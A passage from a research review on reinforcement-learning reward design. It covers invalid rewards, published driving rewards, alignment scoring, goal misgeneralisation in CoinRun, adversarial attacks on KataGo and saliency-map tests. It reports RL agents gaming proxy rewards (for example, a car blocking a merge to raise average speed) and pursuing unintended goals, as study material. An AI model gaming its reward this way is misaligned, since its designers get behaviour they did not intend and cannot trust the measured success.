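Drinking forever earns the higher average, and Booth and colleagues report the same best policy for this reward. The calculation above overstates the average for the agent that fetches food. It assumes that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food, although the chance of nine steps without thirst is only 39 per cent, and that it then eats for exactly ten steps, the average, before becoming thirsty. It also ignores discounting, the step spent drinking and the one step on which the agent is fed but thirsty. If the agent turns back whenever it becomes thirsty on the way, and those two steps are counted, the average drops to about −0.08. The figure for drinking assumes that each drink prevents thirst until the next one. If the agent can still become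 thirsty one time in ten, drinking averages 0.17, which is still more than the 0.13 calculated for fetching food.

When the food is three steps away, the same rough calculation gives 7.9 / 16 = 0.49, so fetching food scores higher than drinking. The fuller calculation gives about 0.32, only slightly higher than drinking. A designer who saw only this layout might well conclude that the reward was sound.

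The second number causes much of the harm. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) trained agents on many Hungry Thirsty rewards, including two that differ only in that number. With [−5, 0, 3.25, 5], agents averaged 31.6 fed steps per episode by the end of training, although results varied widely with the algorithm and its settings. With [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5], they averaged 1.2.

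In the sessions run by Booth and colleagues, 83 per cent of participants ranked states by how good they seemed, as P25 did, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. P23 understood this and warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state and failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

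Booth and colleagues call this failure to consider how reward accumulates the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base this on their reading of the transcripts, not on an experiment, and the figures are consistent with other causes. More participants ranked states than submitted invalid rewards, so at least some who ranked states ended up with a valid reward. Other participants relied on folklore, such as "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important", or switched between several strategies within the hour.

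### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even a valid reward may work well only with the algorithm and settings the designer used while tuning it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well on its training data and poorly elsewhere. A reward is overfitted if it beats another reward under the tuning conditions but loses to it over a wider range of conditions.

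To see how much performance depends on such conditions, they built 5,196 Hungry Thirsty rewards by giving each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by total fed steps over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

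They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often, across all pairs of rewards, two rankings agree on which is better. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never agree. Changing the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, from 0.99 to 0.5 gave 0.04, and from 0.8 to 0.5 gave 0.12. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11. Ties aside, two settings therefore agreed on only 52 to 56 per cent of pairs, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

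Some of this was predictable for the discount rate, which changed the best course for the boat with three steps left. At a discount rate of 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for about 0.2 per cent of an immediate one, so a distant meal hardly matters. The learning rate doesn't change the best policy, only how the agent reaches it, yet the correlation was just as low.

Chance also lowers these correlations, since ten agents per reward give only a rough average. To check that the largest differences were real, Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents on the rewards whose performance had changed most. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents were fed for about 12,600 of 400,000 training steps at a discount rate of 0.99, and for about 94,300 at 0.8. So large reversals occur, but we can't tell from the retests how low the correlation across all 5,196 rewards would be without noise.

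The team also tested 107 of the participants' own rewards, all valid in easy layouts, with Q-learning and three deep reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], led to 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The gap narrowed over 30 further runs, as expected for a case chosen because it was extreme, but remained large, at about 139,000 against 15,000. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

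To test whether participants overfit in practice, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps with at least one algorithm. For example, DDQN agents reached 138,092 fed steps with a reward P20 discarded, but only 1,031 with the one P20 submitted.

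A final reward could fail this test fairly easily. Training lasted a million steps, so 20,000 is a difference of only 2 percentage points, and each participant's final reward had to hold up against several discarded ones under three algorithms. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it can't show whether the final reward was better suited to those. It does show that participants often discarded a reward that would have worked better for someone using a different algorithm or settings.

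A published reward needs to be tested again when it is reused with a new algorithm or new settings. The same problem affects comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward using its own algorithm and then runs a rival algorithm on that reward, the rival starts at a disadvantage. If the team removes a component from its algorithm and performance falls, the component may be useful, or the reward may have been tuned with that component in place. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and measures success, and another that the designer can adjust freely, like any other training setting.

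### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Hungry Thirsty has a known task metric, so anyone can judge whether a reward for it is correct. Driving has no such metric, because a good drive depends on progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car. Knox and colleagues therefore devised eight sanity checks for rewards that can be applied without knowing the correct reward. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. A reward that fails any of the first five checks is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

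| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping and 2 more arguably did; of the 8 studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A higher return for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | A higher return for gambles that people would refuse | 9 of 9 |
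| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward to make agents perform better | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount rate, time step and end of the episode | 9 of 10 |

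The check on preference order compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher return. The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how this can happen. At each step it pays

Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

where each Δ is the change since the last step, d is progress in metres, v is speed in kilometres per hour, c is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and s and o are the shares of the car on the pavement and in the opposite lane. On a trip of 1,000 metres, a car that crashes halfway has earned 500 for progress. The worst possible damage costs it 0.00002, which it could earn back by driving another fiftieth of a millimetre. The other terms come to a few points at most. The parked car earns nothing.

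A reward can pass this check and still tolerate far too many crashes. Let G be the return of a trip, and find the probability of success, p, at which setting out has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose the returns are 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −50 for a crash. Then p is 50/60, so under this reward setting out is better than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, one crash in six trips is one crash every 55 kilometres.

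Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with police-reported collisions in the United States. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where road standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, but discounting would usually shrink the penalty for a crash late in a trip.

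A realistic penalty for crashing might stop an agent from learning to drive, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and might learn that staying still is best. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. They did not test either idea, so their review shows that the published rewards don't match what people want from a car, but not that agents could have learned from better ones.

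Trial and error may partly explain why the rewards had no blatant loopholes. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers who watched their agents would have noticed a car circling like the boat in CoastRunners and changed the reward. The loophole that survived was harder to see, with a racing car staying near the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, even where a faster line existed.

Even careful thought leaves some questions about reward design unsettled. Measuring progress as the share of the route completed, for example, does not distinguish a car that always stops halfway from one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 50 per cent, but Knox and colleagues would much rather have a taxi that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway home. Designers must also weigh progress against time, comfort and injury, which have different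 units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money, as government agencies do when they value a reduction in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

### Scoring a reward before training

Checking one pair of trips at a time shows whether a reward is flawed but not how badly. Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* had proposed earlier. An expert looks at pairs of recorded trajectories and says which one is better, or that they are equally good. The designer calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and counts how often the two agree. The coefficient is

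σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X is the number tied only under the reward and Y is the number tied only in the expert's view. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose an expert has judged five pairs of drives. The reward gives the expert's choice the higher return in three pairs and the lower return in one, and it gives both drives the same return in the last. Then P = 3, Q = 1, X = 1 and Y = 0, so

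σ = (3 − 1) / √(5 × 4) = 0.45

If the designer adjusts a weight so that the reward orders the tied pair as the expert does, P rises to 4, X falls to 0, and the score becomes 3/5 = 0.6. The designer can find this out without training an agent. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state.

The coefficient treats all disagreements alike. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with the returns used above, 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, and add a gamble that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash. The gamble has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a score of 0.67, even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10 per cent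 chance of a crash.

Their 2025 user study tested whether the score helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards and picked the one they thought better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. When they saw only the rewards and the ranking, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of them did no better than chance. When they also saw each reward's score, they were right 93 per cent of the time, and adding a plot of the rankings raised this to 95 per cent. The workload participants reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score and to 1.83 with both the score and the plot.

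The set-up favoured the score. Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories by the task metric, without a human expert, and used the same metric to decide which reward trained the better agents. The score therefore gave participants a strong hint about the answer. Real experts are less consistent, and their preferences may not match the metric others use to judge the agent.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates a harder task. They had to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad between two flags. The reward has eight weights, for things such as distance to the pad, tilt, engine use and crashes. This time, one of the researchers had judged the trajectories from video. All participants could see the returns their current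 weights gave to each pair of clips, and six also saw the coefficient. The participants trained no agents during the session. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

| Saw the score? | Final score | Landing success | Weight adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.68 | 0.00 | 8 |
| No | 0.61 | 0.00 | 21 |
| No | 0.24 | 0.00 | 79 |
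| No | 0.41 | 0.00 | 54 |
| No | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0.00 | 16 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but the groups had only five and six people, so one or two different results could have changed that. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good reward. One participant reached a score of 0.68 but ended up with agents that never landed on the pad, while another stopped at 0.62 and had agents that always did.

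Some of the failures came from weights with the wrong sign. One participant rewarded crashing, and two others rewarded moving away from the pad. All three had a success rate of zero. One of the three could see the score, which was low, at 0.42.

Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so the score saved little repetition. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer do the tuning. The coefficient itself is hard to optimise, because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and stays constant otherwise. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces it with the average over all pairs of

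y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the expert preferred the first trajectory and −1 if the expert preferred the second, G₁ and G₂ are their returns, and α sets how sharply the function switches between −1 and 1. This changes smoothly with the weights, so an algorithm can improve them step by step.

The tanh function also flattens out at both ends. If the reward strongly contradicts one of the expert's judgements, a small change in the weights hardly affects that pair's term, so the judgement has little influence on learning. This helps when the judgement was a mistake. The standard method for learning a reward from comparisons, which minimises an error measure called cross-entropy, keeps adjusting the weights to fit such judgements. Muslimani and colleagues proved that mistaken judgements don't change the best solution under Soft-TAC if fewer than half of the judgements on each pair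 are wrong and some available reward fits all the correct ones. The proof applies as α grows without limit, but their experiments set α to 1.

With 148 judgements from one person, Soft-TAC produced Lunar Lander rewards with a success rate of 0.70, against 0.50 for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw the score did about as well, but agents using the simulator's standard reward landed on the pad every time. The clearest gain over cross-entropy came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where agents trained with Soft-TAC averaged 270.7 seconds for their fastest lap, against 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default reward. The judgements there came from recorded lap times, so no person had to watch the races.

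### What the cost figures cover

Researchers often describe designing rewards by hand as slow and expensive, but they have measured only some of its drawbacks. They have measured the share of invalid rewards in the sessions run by Booth and colleagues, and the weight adjustments and reported workload in the Lunar Lander study, where average workload was 4.1 without the score and 2.8 with it. Those adjustments differ from rounds of ordinary trial and error because participants saw new returns at once, while a designer who judges rewards by behaviour has to train an agent after each change. Muslimani and colleagues did not compare their score with tools such as Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward, because most of these tools require training that would take too long for a session with a participant.

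There is less evidence on how long reward design takes. The 2026 paper calls trial and error costly and time-consuming, citing Booth and colleagues, but that study's sessions all lasted an hour, so they couldn't show how long people need. The 2025 study timed its participants, who took an average of 661 units to choose between rewards without the score and 334 with it (the paper does not give the unit). The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the measurements exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

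None of these studies measured how many hours a person spends designing a reward for a real project. They also share several authors (Knox and Peter Stone each contributed to three of the four main papers), so independent groups have yet to confirm the error rates. Logs of working hours, training runs and discarded rewards from a few engineering teams would provide more evidence about the work involved than another session on a small grid.

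## Experiments that change the conditions after training

The people who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty watched their agents in whatever layouts came up, and some may never have seen the one in which their reward failed. To study this problem directly, other researchers train an agent until it does well, then change the position of the goal, the opponent or the rules of the game, and watch what it does. In one set of experiments, they kept the task and reward the same and changed the size of the network.

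### A coin in a new place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can train on a great many of them and can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

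In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels and then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* show a similar agent heading for the end until time runs out and getting no reward.

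Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline that moved right at random, sometimes jumping. The baseline often got the coin because it often lies on the way. In some of the other 41 per cent of levels, the agent may have died or got stuck before reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would pick up an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so seeing the coin probably influenced them somewhat.

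They call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills under changed conditions but gets little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. This differs from a loss of skill, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides with an agent whose view of the game has altered contrast. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ:

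p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and measures how likely the trajectory is if the policy is pursuing one of them. The second runs over fixed rules d that map each observation to an action without any goal. In both, η is the prior weight on each possibility. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low in the new conditions and the first sum is, on average, larger than the second. On a small grid, this method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path leading to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a mostly random path. The researchers had scripted both paths and concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

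The CoinRun failure came from the training levels rather than the reward. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the reward could not favour getting the coin over reaching the end. The reward itself was correct, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on it. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the reward was badly designed and the boat scored highly on it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the right-hand side or for the wall that always stood beside the coin. They made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which rules out the wall as its destination. But the network's value estimates were highest just before the wall.

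Agents ran past the coin much less often at test when it had been placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. By Armstrong's figures, an agent that always ran right would miss the coin in about 41 per cent of those levels, or 0.8 per cent of all training levels, so even a small loss of reward seems to have been enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find it anywhere at test.

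Other tasks needed more variety during training. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese spread over larger and larger regions around the corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

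### Larger networks with the same reward

A reward that works for one agent can fail for a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they defined a true reward, which they used only to judge the results. They trained networks of different sizes on the proxies, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many weights as the smallest.

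| Setting | How the proxy departs from the true reward | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
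| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but it also raised the average commuting time.

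Invented figures show how both can rise together. Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the car merges and all ten average 15 metres per second, each trip takes 67 seconds. If it stops, the other nine might average 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds each, while the tenth is still waiting when the simulation ends after 300 seconds:

average speed: (9 × 20 + 0) / 10 = 18, up from 15

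average time: (9 × 50 + 300) / 10 = 75, up from 67

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect.

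Within each comparison of network sizes, the task and the reward stayed the same, so neither can explain why a larger network did worse than a smaller one. Across sampled trajectories, most proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even in cases where the true reward later fell. In the merging task, however, average speed correlated negatively with the true reward, so a designer who could measure both would have had some warning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in large models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but not later.

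Whether two of the five failures count as failures depends on whose view defines the true reward. In the COVID simulation, larger networks brought in restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of infection may be unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. Many doctors would probably prefer the larger network in both cases, but the traffic failures are harder to defend.

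Sudden changes are a particular problem for anyone who judges a reward by behaviour, because they cannot be predicted from good results with small networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector rated a bad traffic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 89 per cent of the time, but its rate in the COVID task was 45 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Another reached 88 per cent on COVID but 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. To choose between them, one would have to know what kind of failure to expect.

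### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays far better than any human. It was rewarded for winning, so a badly designed reward is unlikely to explain its defeats. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a second program, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and it could only make legal moves.

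The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

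This adversary won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much KataGo searches, and at this level it is already much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, so it did not win by being better at Go. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so too little search was not the whole explanation. The attack also worked without a computer's precision. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

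Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training an adversary against each defended program. The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun starting a small share of training games from positions in which the attack was under way. For the second, the researchers ran their own nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's.

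| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

All these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The transformer was vulnerable too, so the older convolutional design, which processes the board through small local patches, cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how rings fail. They did not test this by training a program another way.

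The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing. In the alternating rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways to find attacks might allow a more complete defence.

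### Easier versions of Atari games

An agent may do poorly in a changed game only because the change made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their tool, HackAtari, edits an Atari game's memory while the game runs. It can stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. Other changes barely alter the difficulty, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

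A simple measure of the effect, which *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied to altered versions of Breakout throughout training, is

change = (score in altered game − score in original) / score in original

A value of −1 means almost complete failure and 0 means no change. Blüml and colleagues used a similar measure but first subtracted the score of an agent that acts at random. They compared several kinds of agent with about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

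People held or improved their scores in 13 of the 15 altered games, most of them by a wide margin. IMPALA, the deep reinforcement learning agent that coped best, lost more than half its score in ten. Its average over a wider set of altered games was still above that of expert human players, so a large drop does not always mean poor play. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels were unaffected by changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their scores, so difficulty in processing the image does not fully explain the drops. Of these agents, those that used decision trees lost less than 30 per cent of their score in nine games.

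The human scores make it unlikely that the altered games were harder overall. But the researchers chose these 15 variations because they expected people to do well on them and most agents did badly, so the figures don't show how often simplifying a game makes agents do worse. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents could not.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, cues that happen to accompany success in the original game. Their clearest case is a Pong agent that tracked its opponent's paddle to predict the ball's movement. In many other games, scores could also have dropped because the agents lost skill in unfamiliar scenes, as with the altered contrast in CoinRun. Such drops persist with newer methods. *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a fast simulator for Atari-style games, still describes failure under small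 changes as a central challenge. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari variations to test agents trained on 13 games.

### When behavioural tests are enough

Each of these tests checks only what a researcher thought to check. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected that its fixed position might mislead the agent. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or analysed games with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before them. A test that finds a failure also doesn't identify the rule behind it. The permeable wall ruled out one explanation of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. "Keep moving right" fits what the researchers saw, but a further test could contradict it.

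Automated search relies less on human imagination. The Go adversary, for example, found the ring attack without anyone suggesting it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a policy fails. It is much faster because it doesn't have to train an adversary. But a search can stop at the first weakness that wins. Wang and colleagues discovered the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from an earlier stage of training, it found another attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

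For some uses, it is still enough to test an agent's behaviour without interpreting its network. If the test conditions are a random sample of those in which the agent will work, and it completes n independent runs without failing, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand runs, that limit is 0.3 per cent. Testing can also lead to a repair, as it did in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels largely cured the problem. In small games, researchers can calculate exactly how badly a policy could lose to its worst possible opponent. Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent which trained only on the original game but handled enough variations of it would probably be pursuing the intended goal. They also consider altering the environment the only way to expose shortcuts, because saliency maps can highlight all the right objects even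 when the agent uses them in the wrong way.

These experiments cannot cover every condition. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the 3/n rule does not hold against an opponent who chooses the position. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning models, observes that defences usually stop particular attacks and seldom resist others, so an attacker needs to find only one that the defenders missed. Even without an attacker, conditions change. A thousand runs of CoinRun without a failure, all with the coin at the end, would not have shown how the agent behaves when the coin is in the middle.

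*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes looking for the situations that matter most, because training can't cover everything in complex environments. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return, so a rare level has little effect. Minimax regret training instead tries to minimise the largest regret, and an agent that runs past the coin has a large regret on that level however rarely it occurs. The paper's experiments support the approach, but it still needs an environment that can generate such a level, so it can't find the failure if the designer never thought to let the coin move.

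## What has been found inside trained policy networks

If researchers could read an agent's rule from its network, they would not have to guess which conditions to test. They can inspect all the weights and activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next for a given input), but it is hard to work out what those numbers stand for and which of them affect the choice of action.

### Saliency maps

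Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. Let I be the current frame, A(I) a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A(I)

and the saliency of the patch is

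S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of scores that the network gives to the actions before converting them into probabilities. In other words, one squares the change in each score, adds the squares and halves the total.

Suppose a Pong agent scores the moves up, stay and down at 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 (invented figures). If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a corner changes only the last score, to −0.9, the corner's saliency is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues calculated saliency for patches five pixels apart to map the whole screen, and made a second map from changes in the network's value estimate.

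The researchers watched a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, and thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle. They concluded instead that the agent was repeating a precise series of moves, which worked because the ball and the opponent always behaved in the same way. This may be right, but the map doesn't establish it. The agent had a memory, and the blur affected only the current frame, so the network could still have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames and used it to choose its moves.

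A better test used networks whose source of information was already known. These networks learned to copy an expert agent's moves from frames in which pixels at the top marked the expert's most likely move. Control networks saw random pixels there instead. Both kinds played at least as well as people and looked the same in play, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which networks relied on the hints.

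The maps also helped reveal a possible fault in a reward. Partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents failed to avoid ghosts, and in the maps they appeared to be tracking the corridors they had cleared instead of the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then looked at the reward and noticed that it was zero for being caught. A person can tell that being caught is bad, but the agent lost only the points it might have collected afterward. They suggested using such findings to guide training, but left this to future work.

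### Changing the game to test a map

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but researchers had run a further experiment to check only three of the 46. Some seemed impossible to check, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could rule out such a misunderstanding.

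Blurring also produces images that never occur in the game, so a network's response to them may have little to do with ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game itself, using versions of two Atari games in which they could control every object. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score many points behind it. Saliency is often high around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim for it. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel when the wall is moved sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels in some places, but the map did not support the claim that it does so in general.

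In the maze game Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died earlier, so the display did influence its play. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course in every case, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). Enemies had also seemed to become more salient as they approached, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

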